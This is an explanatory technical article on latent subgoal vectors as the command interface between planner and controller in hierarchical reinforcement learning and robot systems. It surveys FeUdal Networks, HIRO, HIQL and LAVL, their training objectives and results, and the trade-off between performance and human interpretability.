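# Latent subgoal vectors as the interface between high-level and low-level policies

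## A planner, a controller and the command between them

Many robots and game-playing programs divide their decisions between two learned components that run at different speeds. The slower one, the planner, chooses an intermediate target, or subgoal. The faster one, the controller, turns that subgoal and the latest sensor readings into movements. Engineers have expressed subgoals as skill names, short programs, English sentences, points on a camera image and whole pictures. In some systems, the planner instead sends a subgoal vector, a list of numbers whose meaning is learned during training and which people can't read directly.

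Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot tells it to "put the mug in the dishwasher". Its planner receives the instruction and a camera image. The first step is to get the mug off the counter, and the planner sends the controller a few hundred numbers as its command. If the gripper then drifts towards the wine glass beside the mug, the owner cannot tell from the numbers whether the planner chose the wrong object or the controller missed the right one. If the planner sent sentences instead, such as "pick up the mug by the handle", the owner could read them on a screen. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a similar robot that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a four-minute run while its planner produces "latent goals" for its controller.

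### Two policies at two speeds

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the agent improves its policy by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number, called the reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over time. Robots often learn by imitation instead, where training adjusts the policy to match the actions of human operators in recorded demonstrations.

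A two-level agent has two policies. Write $s_t$ for the state at time step $t$ (for the kitchen robot, the camera image and the positions of its joints), $\ell$ for the task, $g_t$ for the subgoal and $a_t$ for the action. Then

$$g_t \sim \pi_{\text{high}}(g \mid s_t, \ell) \quad \text{whenever } t \text{ is a multiple of } k,$$

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\text{low}}(a \mid s_t, g_t) \quad \text{at every step.}$$

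The planner $\pi_{\text{high}}$ chooses a new subgoal every $k$ steps, and in the simplest version the subgoal stays fixed until the next choice. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum et al., 2018) describes nearly this scheme, but it uses $c$ for $k$ and its planner receives no $\ell$, because the reward defines the task. Other papers call the planner the manager and the controller the worker, names from feudal reinforcement learning. Roboticists often call them System 2 and System 1, after the psychology of slow and fast thinking.

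In Figure's *Helix*, the planner updates 7 to 9 times a second and the controller produces 200 outputs a second, so $k$ is roughly 22 to 29 controller steps per command. Covering many steps with one command is much of the appeal. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out that a sequence of hundreds of elementary steps may shrink to a handful of high-level decisions, which makes both learning and planning easier. However, commands can become outdated. If someone moves the mug just after the planner has processed an image, the controller's latest camera frame shows the new position, but its command was computed for the old one. According to *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (October 2026), guidance can age by a full planner interval, and computing and transmitting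 it adds further delay.

In current robots the planner is usually a vision-language model (VLM), a large neural network that takes images and text as input and was trained on enormous numbers of captioned pictures and documents. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes the usual recipe, which is to continue training a finished VLM on robot data until it outputs actions alongside text or instead of it. Inside such a network, every word and image patch is represented by an embedding, a list of numbers that the network computes. Training tends to give similar embeddings to inputs that matter in similar ways. Each embedding is a point in a latent space, whose axes need not correspond to named quantities. For example, the fortieth number in an embedding of a kitchen might not be the height of the mug or any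 other quantity an engineer could look up.

Kadam and Parsa also write out a hierarchical VLA as a formula. Their planner receives the instruction, while their controller receives the current images, the robot's joint readings and the planner's output, but not the instruction. The words "in the dishwasher" can therefore affect the arm only through the planner's command. In *Dream What I Can* (2026), a manipulation system, the controller gets the instruction as well as the planner's subgoals, so inspecting the subgoals covers only one of the two routes from the instruction to the arm.

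### Six formats for a command

The command interface is whatever passes from planner to controller, in whatever format. Gao and colleagues compare the options by what each makes possible, and Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, organise their whole review around the same choice. For the mug, the options come out roughly like this:

| Format | Example | Who can read it | What it can express |
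|---|---|---|---|
| Skill name | `grasp(mug)` | Anyone with the list of skills | Only behaviours already in the robot's library |
| Program | Code that finds the handle, closes the gripper, checks for contact and retries | A programmer | Loops, conditions and exact numbers, within the functions available |
| Sentence | "Pick up the mug by the handle" | Anyone | Almost any step of a task, but exact positions and finger movements only clumsily |
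| Coordinates or waypoints | The handle's pixel position and a path to the rack | Anyone who draws them over the camera image | Precise places and routes, but not grip force or slipping |
| Image | A picture of the mug standing in the rack | Anyone | The layout of the whole scene, including details that do not matter |
| Learned vector | A few hundred numbers | Nobody, without further tools | Whatever training has put there, possibly including touch and sound |

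Skill names and programs are the easiest commands to audit, but they also restrict the planner the most. A planner that can only call skills by name cannot get a robot to open a dishwasher unless someone has supplied a skill for it, even if the plan is sensible.

Sentences work less well as commands than one might expect. The best direct evidence comes from *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one controller for a real robot arm to accept whole tasks ("put the carrot in the pot"), subtasks, elementary motions ("move left"), paths for the gripper, points in the image and mixtures of these. A person then took the planner's place and could change the command at most once every two seconds, too slowly to steer the arm by hand. When the person could use every style of command, the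 arm succeeded almost every time. When the person could use only one, the best style depended on the problem. Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, which the controller could grasp without recognising their names, and elementary motions worked best where the task depended on spatial relations. Task and subtask sentences were not the best style in any category.

In one failure case, a VLM planner that could issue only subtasks recognised that the arm had mistaken a mushroom for a hammer. It could not send "move up and right", so it repeated "reach for the hammer", and the arm made the same mistake again.

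Chen and colleagues wrote all their commands as text, including pixel coordinates, so a person can read every one. The commands that failed used the coarse wording typical of robot datasets. The experiment didn't test a learned vector, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better than the full set of readable commands.

Images carry more information than sentences, and anyone can inspect them. In *Dream What I Can*, the planner learns from video alone and generates a few images of future moments, which any compatible, separately trained controller can then pursue. But generating images can be slow. Zhong and colleagues cite one system that needed about ten seconds to generate an eight-frame goal video, and another that cut generation to a single step but still reached only 7 to 10 control cycles a second. These figures are from mid-2025 and hardware is improving, but faster hardware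 won't remove the excess detail in images. A picture of the mug in the rack has to show the mug at an exact angle, which a controller may struggle to reproduce even though the angle doesn't matter.

The same choice arises in navigation. *WayTrace* (2026), a system for finding routes through cities, cites two navigation systems that split the work between a remote model and an onboard model. One system passes waypoints between its models, and the other passes latent features. WayTrace uses language, partly because that "keeps every decision interpretable".

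### Three kinds of vector

Researchers use "latent goal", "latent plan" and "subgoal vector" for vectors that get their meaning in different ways. How much of that meaning an outsider could recover depends on where it comes from.

Some vectors represent a state to reach. In the system that Nachum and colleagues built, the subgoal has one number for each position measurement in the state. It specifies a desired change, so after $c$ steps the new state should be close to $s_t + g_t$. For their simulated four-legged robot, these numbers are positions and orientations of the torso and limbs, so an engineer can draw the target pose. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) also uses target states, but represents them in a latent space. A world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, turns an instruction into a sequence of latent subgoals, and a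 search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted outcomes come near them. Nobody can tell what state such a subgoal represents from its coordinates, but one can still check whether the robot reached it by encoding the new camera image and measuring the distance between the two.

Other vectors select a behaviour. The planner picks a value of $z$, and a single controller, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, behaves differently for different values. Klissarov and colleagues call $z$ an identifier. In one common training scheme, a second network is trained to infer $z$ from what the agent does. This requires different values to produce distinguishable behaviour, but not behaviour that a person would have a name for. One value might make the kitchen robot close its gripper and lift, on the mug or the wine glass, whichever is in front of it. Learning what a value does means running the controller with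 it and watching. This is less laborious when $z$ is continuous, because nearby values then correspond to similar behaviour.

The remaining kind is a hidden feature that conditions the controller. The planner computes this feature while processing the scene, and the controller takes it as an extra input. The training objective measures only whether the final actions are right, so it doesn't tie the feature to a target state or a set of behaviours. The feature might encode which object to grasp, where it is, how far the task has progressed, or some mixture that is useful only to this particular controller.

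Surveys disagree about whether this last arrangement counts as a hierarchy. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, class it as monolithic and reserve "hierarchical" for systems with interpretable intermediate outputs and separately trained parts. Kadam and Parsa put it in a separate category. The first classification is reasonable because when the two components train as one, the "command" is a layer in the middle of a large network, and calling it a goal is a choice of words. Figure describes the vectors in Helix as goals, but the training it reports for the original system is a regression loss on the robot's actions, which doesn't show that the vectors are goals rather than conditioning features.

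### Why send numbers at all

Designers have three main reasons for using latent vectors. One is that some things are hard to put in words, such as how firmly to hold a wet ceramic handle. Zhong and colleagues say that latent vectors have a compact structure, carry task information that is difficult to specify explicitly, and can include touch and sound, which sentences and image coordinates usually leave out. The results from Chen and colleagues weaken this argument for positions and directions, which readable commands handled well, but not for force, which none of their command styles specified.

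Speed is the second reason. A VLM produces a sentence word by word, and producing an image takes even longer. Gao and colleagues report that HiRT, a vector-based system, doubled the control frequency with similar success on static tasks, and raised success on tasks with moving objects from 48% to 75%. This gain comes from letting a fast controller run without waiting for a slow VLM. Systems that pass sentences can do this too, so the result doesn't show how much the vector itself contributes.

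Joint training is probably the strongest argument for using a vector as the command. Because a vector is continuous, the error in the robot's final actions can be passed back through it to adjust the planner as well as the controller, which is called end-to-end training. Nobody has to define the subgoals in advance or label thousands of demonstrations with them. A sentence blocks the error from passing back to the planner, because choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient.

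Someone responsible for the robot's conduct has reason to dislike the same design. Klissarov and colleagues count interpretability among the benefits of hierarchy, because people can follow "reach the stairs" far more easily than a stream of joint forces, and can correct it. A system with unreadable commands keeps the hierarchy's speed but loses that benefit. Gao and colleagues similarly describe less manual design "at the cost of interpretability". Zhong and colleagues go further and suggest that latent commands may be unsuitable where strict safety or reliability guarantees apply, since people cannot step in and correct them as they can a sentence. This is a judgement from a survey of the field, with no experiment to support it. In the kitchen, for example, an owner who reads "pick up the wine glass" can stop the arm before it moves. A robot can still fail to carry out a readable command.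 In the hammer case the command was correct and the arm went to the mushroom anyway, but anyone who had read the command would have known to look for the fault in the controller.

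## How reinforcement learning gives a subgoal vector its meaning

Before training, a subgoal vector means nothing, because the planner outputs arbitrary numbers and the controller reacts to them arbitrarily. Whether the numbers come to stand for something, such as "the mug is off the counter", depends on what the training rewards. Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, long before robots had vision-language planners. Only some of their solutions let an outsider work out what a vector refers to.

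### What to achieve, not how

Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a chain of command modelled on a medieval fiefdom. Each level sets a task for the level below and rewards it for completing the task, without specifying the movements. They tested this on a maze divided into quarters, then quarters of quarters, down to single squares. At the intermediate levels, a planner could order a move north, south, east or west between regions of a given size, or a search inside the current region. The level below took the order as part of its input and issued its own order at a finer scale, and so on until the lowest level took a step.

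They called their main rule reward hiding. A lower level earns reward only for obeying its orders, whether or not the larger task succeeds. If the kitchen robot's planner wrongly orders the arm to the wine glass, a controller that reaches the glass still gets full reward. The controller can therefore learn to reach things before the planner has learned what to order. Because the controller's reward depends only on execution, the rule also helps with the problem of deciding whether a bad outcome came from a poor goal or poor execution, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as credit assignment across levels.

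In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first but later found the goal much faster. The same happened after the researchers moved the goal. They had barely tuned either method and advised caution about the comparison. The system also had to learn to follow commands that the task never required, which is wasteful if the task never changes.

An order such as "south" has meaning through its satisfaction condition, which is that the agent is in the region to the south. Anyone with a map can check this. The order also influences the choices of the level below, and Dayan and Hinton describe this influence as the meaning the lower level attaches to the command. In the maze, the reward trains the lower level to make choices that satisfy the command. With learned vectors, the effect on the lower level may not match a satisfaction condition. If a goal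 is defined by states, an observer could check whether it has been met without knowing anything about the controller. But a goal defined only by its effect on the controller has no satisfaction condition, as with the behaviour-selecting vectors and hidden features described earlier.

### FeUdal Networks: a direction in a learned space

A video game screen doesn't come with a map divided into regions. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the compass orders with directions in a latent space that the agent learns from pixels. At each time step $t$, the network computes an action as follows:

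1. A vision network turns the screen $x_t$ into features $z_t$, which the planner and the controller share.
2. The planner maps $z_t$ to its own latent state $s_t$. A recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, then outputs a vector $\hat g_t$. Dividing by its length gives the goal, $g_t = \hat g_t / \lVert \hat g_t \rVert$. Every goal therefore has length 1, and only its direction carries information.
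3. A linear projection $\phi$ compresses the sum of recent goals into 16 numbers, $w_t = \phi\left(\sum_{i=t-c}^{t} g_i\right)$, with $c = 10$. The planner outputs a new goal at every step, but the sum changes smoothly.
4. The controller's own recurrent network outputs a matrix $U_t$ with one row of 16 numbers for each possible action. The product $U_t w_t$ gives each action a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities: $\pi_t = \text{softmax}(U_t w_t)$.

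The projection $\phi$ computes $Wx$, without the bias $b$ that an ordinary linear layer adds. With a bias, training could shrink $W$ to zero, so that $w_t$ equalled $b$ whatever the planner sent, and the controller could play the game on its own. Without a bias, a zero $W$ gives every action the same score and the agent acts at random. Flipping the sign of all the recent goals flips the sign of every score, so the most likely action becomes the least likely. This design stops the controller from ignoring the goal, but it doesn't give the goal a meaning, because an arbitrary code would influence the actions too.

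The meaning comes from the intrinsic reward, which compares each recent goal with the change in the latent state since the planner issued it:

$$r^I_t = \frac{d_{\cos}(s_t - s_{t-1},\, g_{t-1}) + \dots + d_{\cos}(s_t - s_{t-c},\, g_{t-c})}{c}, \qquad d_{\cos}(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{\alpha^\top \beta}{\lVert\alpha\rVert\,\lVert\beta\rVert}.$$

Here $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Suppose the latent space had only two dimensions and the goal were $(0.6, 0.8)$:

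| Change in latent state | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $(3, 4)$ | $(1.8 + 3.2)/5$ | 1 |
| $(3, 0)$ | $1.8/3$ | 0.6 |
| $(4, -3)$ | $(2.4 - 2.4)/5$ | 0 |
| $(-3, -4)$ | $(-1.8 - 3.2)/5$ | −1 |

A tiny move of $(0.03, 0.04)$ would also score 1, because distance doesn't count. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a controller can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction, such as "swim up for air", can also be useful in many places. They relaxed reward hiding by training the controller to maximise the game's reward plus $\alpha$ times the intrinsic reward, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

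The planner learns from the game's reward alone, through the update

$$\nabla g_t = A^M_t\, \nabla_\theta\, d_{\cos}(s_{t+c} - s_t,\, g_t(\theta)).$$

The factor $A^M_t$, the advantage, is the return that followed minus the planner's estimate of it. Suppose the latent state moved by $(3, 4)$ over ten steps. If the return was higher than predicted, the update turns the goal towards $(0.6, 0.8)$, the direction of that movement, and if it was lower, the update turns the goal away. The calculation treats the states as fixed because the network could otherwise raise the cosine by changing how it represents states, without choosing better goals.

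This update ignores the controller's individual actions, as if the planner moved the state directly. It would be exact if the controller's movements followed a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the goal direction, with probability proportional to $e^{d_{\cos}}$. Early in training they don't, so the update is only a heuristic. The assumption becomes more accurate as the intrinsic reward trains the controller to follow goals.

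### When the controller's error trains the goals

Every part of this network is differentiable, so a simpler option would be end-to-end training, which passes the controller's error back into the planner. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this would deprive the goals of "any semantic meaning" and leave them as internal variables of the model.

A loss that depends only on actions can't distinguish one code for the subgoals from another. If someone rotated every vector that the planner sends and adjusted $\phi$ to undo the rotation, the actions would stay the same, and so would the loss. The intrinsic reward can distinguish between codes because it compares goals with changes in the state, so rotating the goals alone would lower the reward.

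The researchers also trained a version end to end, with the same architecture, gradients flowing from the controller into the planner, and no intrinsic reward. It learned to some degree, but scored clearly worse than the full system. A version whose goals were absolute positions and one that trained the planner with a standard policy gradient also scored clearly worse. A version whose controller received only the intrinsic reward did better than these three, but worse than the full system. These comparisons measure game scores, not whether anyone could read the goals, so the claim about meaning rests on the argument. Because the end-to-end version both changed the planner's update and removed the intrinsic reward, its lower scores can't be attributed to either change alone.

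The researchers tried to interpret the full system's goals in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a room full of traps and fetch a key before scoring any points. For the goal $g_t$ at each moment $t$, they searched the later frames for the state $s_{t'}$ that maximised $d_{\cos}(s_{t'} - s_t, g_t)$. They then counted how often each frame was the best match. A few frames were the best match repeatedly, and two of them showed the player roughly at the ladder and the key, which other researchers had earlier picked by hand as subgoals for this room.

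This is encouraging, but the search always returns some frame, even if no later state fits the goal well. It also considers only states that the agent later visited, and any successful agent passes the ladder and the key. A stricter test would check whether goals pointed to the ladder even when the agent failed to reach it.

They used a different method for the submarine game Seaquest. They picked a goal the planner had issued, fed it to the controller for a whole episode and mapped where the submarine went. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the sea, and one made it surface for air. This method shows how a goal affects the controller, whether or not the goal corresponds to a state.

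### Whether the goals did the work

FeUdal Networks performed well on games that reward planning ahead. The agent solved the first room of Montezuma's Revenge in under 200 million training steps and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. The baseline, an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) with a similar number of parameters and no hierarchy, needed more than 300 million steps to solve the same room. On Frostbite, the best hierarchical agent outscored the rest by a factor of seven, but the LSTM did better on Alien, Seaquest and Breakout.

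In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) wrote that FeUdal Networks had not demonstrated clear benefits over the LSTM. This is a harsh summary of the published curves, given the results on Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, although those curves average the best five of 100 runs with random settings. Their more serious objection is that a controller that also receives the task reward can learn much of the task for itself, so a good score doesn't show that the planner's goals were useful. The ablation is consistent with this, since removing the task reward from the controller lowered the scores. The controller in their own agent, Director, learns only from reaching the planner's latent goals. Director succeeded in a wide range of environments, so the controller doesn't need task reward, though adding it still helped.

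### HIRO: goals in raw coordinates

Nachum and colleagues avoided the question of what a latent direction means by using raw position measurements as goals. The intrinsic reward in their system, HIRO, is the negative distance to the target:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2.$$

With a goal of $(3, 4)$, a move of $(3, 4)$ scores 0, the maximum, and a move of $(3, 0)$ scores −4. A move of $(6, 8)$ overshoots and scores −5, although the cosine reward would give it its maximum score. Between planner decisions, a fixed rule subtracts each movement from the goal, so the target stays in the same place while the robot walks towards it.

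Even these goals change in effect as the controller learns. The same goal comes to produce different movements, so old records are no longer an accurate guide to what the planner's goals achieve. HIRO therefore revises the goals in its records. For each stored stretch of behaviour, it considers ten candidate goals, including the original and the displacement that occurred, and keeps the one under which the current controller would be most likely to take the recorded actions. Without this correction, training went noticeably worse on the harder tasks. Because a goal's effect changes during learning, anyone auditing a system that is still learning will find a log of its goals hard to interpret without the version of the controller that received them.

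In simulated tasks with a four-legged robot, HIRO succeeded 99% of the time in a maze, 92% when the robot had to push a block aside, and 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and cross. When the researchers expressed subgoals in a learned representation in the style of FeUdal Networks instead of raw coordinates, success fell to zero on all three tasks. They suggest that raw coordinates give the controller a useful reward from the first step, whereas a learned space is initially noise. They had no access to the original FeUdal code and imitated its main ideas within their own system. The tasks also suited raw coordinates, because the robot always knew its position.

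The advantage disappears without that knowledge. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ran HIRO's published code on robots with simulated range sensors instead of coordinates, and it performed poorly. Giving it the true location was critical to its success. A kitchen robot with a camera has a similar problem, because it doesn't receive the mug's coordinates and the distance between two raw images is a poor measure of how far apart two situations are.

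### HIQL: subgoals from a value function

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gives subgoal vectors meaning in another way. Its agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings and must then reach any goal state $g$ it is given. It first learns a value function $V(s, g)$. The reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches $g$, so $V$ is roughly the negative of the number of steps from state $s$ to $g$, with later steps counting less. Learning $V$ requires only sequences of states, so it can use recordings that don't include actions.

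The obvious next step would be to choose actions that lead to higher values. This fails for distant goals, because one step changes the value only slightly and errors in $V$ grow with distance. Park and colleagues analysed a toy case in which an agent stands on a line, $T$ steps from its goal, and the error in $V$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the true value. A single policy steps the wrong way with probability

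$$p(T) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a planner that picks a subgoal $k$ steps away and a controller that heads for it, the probability is at most $p(T/k) + p(k)$, as if each of them faced a much shorter journey. With $T = 100$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, the single policy errs 44% of the time, little better than a coin toss, and the two-level agent at most 16%. The planner compares states that are far apart, whose values differ a lot, and the controller uses $V$ only at short range, where it is accurate. The analysis assumes independent errors at different states, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for a smooth neural network.

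HIQL extracts both policies from the same value function by weighted imitation. The planner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta\,(V(s_{t+k},\,g) - V(s_t,\,g))} \log \pi^h(s_{t+k} \mid s_t, g)\right]$$

and the controller maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta\,(V(s_{t+1},\,s_{t+k}) - V(s_t,\,s_{t+k}))} \log \pi^\ell(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+k})\right].$$

The planner learns to predict the state recorded $k$ steps later, where $k$ was 25 in most of the experiments. Training gives most weight to stretches of the recordings that made progress towards the final goal. With $\beta = 1$, a stretch that raises the value by 3 counts about 20 times as much as one that makes no progress. The controller learns to copy individual actions, with most weight on those that made progress towards the subgoal.

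Predicting a whole image 25 steps ahead would be hard, so the planner predicts a compressed version. The value function takes the form $V(s, \phi(g))$, where $\phi$ squeezes a goal state into ten numbers, and the planner outputs $\phi(s_{t+k})$. The vector thus keeps the information about a state that helps to predict how long it takes to get there. The results below are percentages of the maximum score, for a version without hierarchy and for HIQL with full states or vectors as subgoals:

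| Simulated task | No hierarchy | HIQL, full states | HIQL, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, four-legged robot | 51 | 87 | 88 |
| Largest maze, four-legged robot | 30 | 56 | 39 |
| Kitchen tasks, robot arm | 51 | 37 | 68 |
| CALVIN, robot arm | 8 | 23 | 44 |

Subgoal vectors clearly helped the robot arms, although the CALVIN results varied widely between runs. In the mazes, they made little difference or lowered performance. A maze position is already a compact goal, while the state of a kitchen includes many details that don't matter for the next step.

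Because $\phi$ is a function of states, it can also help interpret the planner's output. In a maze that the agent saw only as images, Park and colleagues encoded the possible positions and marked the one whose vector was closest to the planner's. The marked positions were sensible waypoints toward the goal. As with the search in Montezuma's Revenge, this method always finds a closest match, so the distance to the match matters as much as which position it is.

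In practice, HIQL performed better when $\phi$ received the current state as well as the goal, so the same ten numbers may refer to different places depending on where the agent is. An overseer would therefore have to encode the candidates again at each step. On image tasks, letting the controller's error adjust $\phi$ also improved performance. Those vectors still come from states, but the features they keep depend partly on what helped the controller.

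### LAVL: a better distance

A vector that gets its meaning from a value function also inherits the function's mistakes. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Kang, Kim and Oh plotted values in a maze. An ordinary network of the kind HIQL uses gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even if walls made the route there long. The kitchen robot would make the same kind of mistake if it treated a mug behind a closed glass door as within reach.

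Their method, Latent-Aligned Value Learning (LAVL), makes the value a distance in latent space:

$$V(s, g) = -\lVert \psi_S(s) - \psi_G(\phi(g)) \rVert_2.$$

One network, $\psi_S$, maps the current state into the space, and another, $\psi_G$, maps the goal. Two points on either side of a wall can then be far apart in the space. A further loss term penalises jumps in value between neighbouring states. The planner and controller learn as in HIQL, but $\phi$ takes only the goal as input, so a place has the same subgoal vector wherever the robot is. An overseer could therefore encode a set of known places once and reuse the vectors.

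LAVL achieved the best result on 20 of 22 datasets in OGBench, a standard set of simulated tasks. Its average success rate fell only from 94% in medium mazes to 85% in giant ones, while HIQL's fell from 87% to 21%. The difference was also large on robot-arm tasks. In one that involves moving a single cube, HIQL reached 15% and a method with similar value learning but no hierarchy reached 53%, so HIQL's hierarchy seems to have hurt its performance. Klissarov and colleagues caution that a poorly suited decomposition can slow learning or lead to worse policies. But LAVL also has two levels and reached 83% on the cube task, which suggests that much of HIQL's problem was its value function and the subgoals derived from it.

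Kang and colleagues also replaced LAVL's value architecture with three others, keeping the rest of the method unchanged. On a task with several household-like objects, success dropped from 88% to below 20%. The form of the distance therefore matters a great deal. It is less clear how much the goal-only vector contributes, because the comparison with HIQL changes the value network, the loss and the vector together. LAVL still moved three cubes successfully only 11% of the time, and another hierarchical method, OTA, outperformed it in two of the humanoid mazes.

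*Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) keeps HIQL's planner but changes the controller to output several actions at a time.

### Goals with less and less state behind them

In other recent methods, a vector's meaning depends more on the controller. In *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the encoder still turns the current state and a target state into a vector, but it learns through the controller's loss. The planner then learns to predict that vector. One can still encode a candidate state and compare it with a command. However, the controller's loss doesn't push the encoder to separate two targets that require the same actions. If picking up the mug and picking up the glass took identical movements, one vector could represent both.

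*When to Re-Plan* (2026) applies FeUdal-style directions to a model that solves puzzles. Each subgoal is a direction of change in the controller's hidden state and does not refer to anything outside the model. The model did best on abstract visual puzzles when it kept each subgoal for three to six steps. When it issued a new one at every step, it did worse than with no subgoals. HIQL, however, queries its planner at every step without a noticeable loss. A plausible reason is that HIQL's successive subgoals refer to nearby states and so tend to be similar, whereas nothing outside the puzzle model keeps its subgoals consistent.

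In the most extreme case, commands have no target state. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) starts with a network that has learned to predict the actions of goal-directed agents without receiving their goals as input. A second network, the planner, issues a command by applying a linear transformation to the first network's internal activations for a variable number of steps. Some of these transformations make the first network produce the actions needed to complete a particular goal, and sequences of them can combine goals in new ways. The method learned faster than an earlier hierarchical method on tasks with several stages. A transformation of activations doesn't encode a place or scene, so there is no list of states to compare it with.

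This also makes it hard to tell whether the agent has achieved the planner's goal. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (2026) considers a model that learns to predict whether the current goal has been satisfied. The model needs an independent source of correct answers, because it would learn nothing from training on its own predictions. The map provided those answers in Dayan and Hinton's maze, and the robot's coordinates provide them in HIRO. For a vector defined only by its effect on the controller, someone has to supply a separate source.

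## How much a subgoal vector must carry

A subgoal vector is usually much shorter than a full description of a state, and the planner can't specify anything that depends on the missing details. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), who also built HIRO, replaced its raw coordinates with learned goals in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* and derived a limit on how much reward this can lose.

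### Two states with one code

Suppose the kitchen robot's gripper can move left to the mug or right to the wine glass. An encoder $f$ maps each state to a vector, and the planner's goal $g$ is a vector in the same space. The controller reaches a state $s'$ and gets a higher reward the closer $f(s')$ is to $g$.

If the two outcomes have different codes, the planner can select either one. If instead $f(\text{mug}) = f(\text{glass}) = 0$, both moves earn the controller the same reward whatever $g$ the planner sends, so training does not push its choice to depend on $g$. If the controller learns to always move right, no $g$ will get it to the mug. When the task reward is 1 for reaching the mug and 0 for reaching the glass, the robot then earns 0 instead of 1. When the task reward is the same for both, sharing a code does not reduce what the robot earns.

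Nachum and colleagues write $\Psi(s, g)$ for the behaviour that the controller produces in state $s$ when it receives goal $g$. They define the sub-optimality of this mapping as

$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) = \sup_{s}\left(V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi^*_{\text{hier}}}(s)\right).$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects from state $s$ onwards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The policy $\pi^*$ is the best one that can choose any behaviour at each planner decision, and $\pi^*_{\text{hier}}$ is the best one that must choose by sending a goal. The supremum is the greatest difference across states. In the example where only the mug gives reward, the sub-optimality is 1, ignoring the discount.

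### A bound on the lost reward

Calculating this gap directly would require both optimal policies. The theorem instead asks whether, for every behaviour $\pi$, some goal makes the controller produce nearly the same results. Let $P_\pi(s_{t+k} \mid s_t)$ be the distribution of states $k$ steps after the robot starts behaviour $\pi$. A function $\varphi(s_t, \pi)$ picks a goal meant to reproduce $\pi$, and $\tilde\pi = \Psi(s_t, \varphi(s_t, \pi))$ is what the controller does when it receives that goal. Suppose that for every state and behaviour

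$$\frac{1}{\bar w}\sum_{k=1}^{c} \gamma^{k-1} w_k\, D_{\text{TV}}\big(P_\pi(s_{t+k} \mid s_t)\,\Vert\,P_{\tilde\pi}(s_{t+k} \mid s_t)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

Then

$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) \le C\epsilon, \qquad C = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^c}\, R_{\max}\, \bar w.$$

The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, so it runs from 0 to 1. The planner decides every $c$ steps, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in any state. The weight $w_k$ is 1 for each step before the next decision except the last, where it is $1/(1-\gamma)$ because everything afterwards depends on where that step ends. The discounted sum $\bar w = \sum_k \gamma^{k-1} w_k$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

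The constant is large, about 2,070 when $\gamma = 0.99$, $c = 10$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. Total rewards lie between −100 and 100 in this case, so no gap can exceed 200, and the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.097. In the mug example $\epsilon$ is 1, because the controller is certain to reach the glass when the desired behaviour is certain to reach the mug. The bound gives no useful guarantee there, even if the task gives the same reward for both objects. A small $\epsilon$ is therefore sufficient for near-optimal control, but not necessary.

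### From the bound to a training objective

To get something a network can learn, Nachum and colleagues use a simple model of the future. In this model, a state is a likely result of a behaviour if its code lies close to a predicted code $\varphi$. They prove that the same bound holds when the model's predictions are accurate enough and the controller's reward includes two correction terms as well as the distance to $g$. Up to a constant, the training loss is

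$$\sum_{k=1}^{c} \gamma^{k-1} w_k \left[ D\big(f(s_{t+k}), \varphi\big) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s \sim \rho}\, e^{-D(f(\tilde s),\, \varphi)} \right],$$

where $D$ is a distance and a second network computes $\varphi$ from the current state and the next $c$ recorded actions. The first term pulls $\varphi$ towards the code of the state that the robot reached. The second pushes it away from the codes of states $\tilde s$ drawn at random from the recordings, whose distribution is $\rho$. Without the second term, $f$ could map every state to the same point and achieve a perfect score.

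The guarantee doesn't fully apply to the trained system, because the theorem covers the worst case over all states and behaviours, while training averages over recorded experience and treats each behaviour as a fixed sequence of actions.

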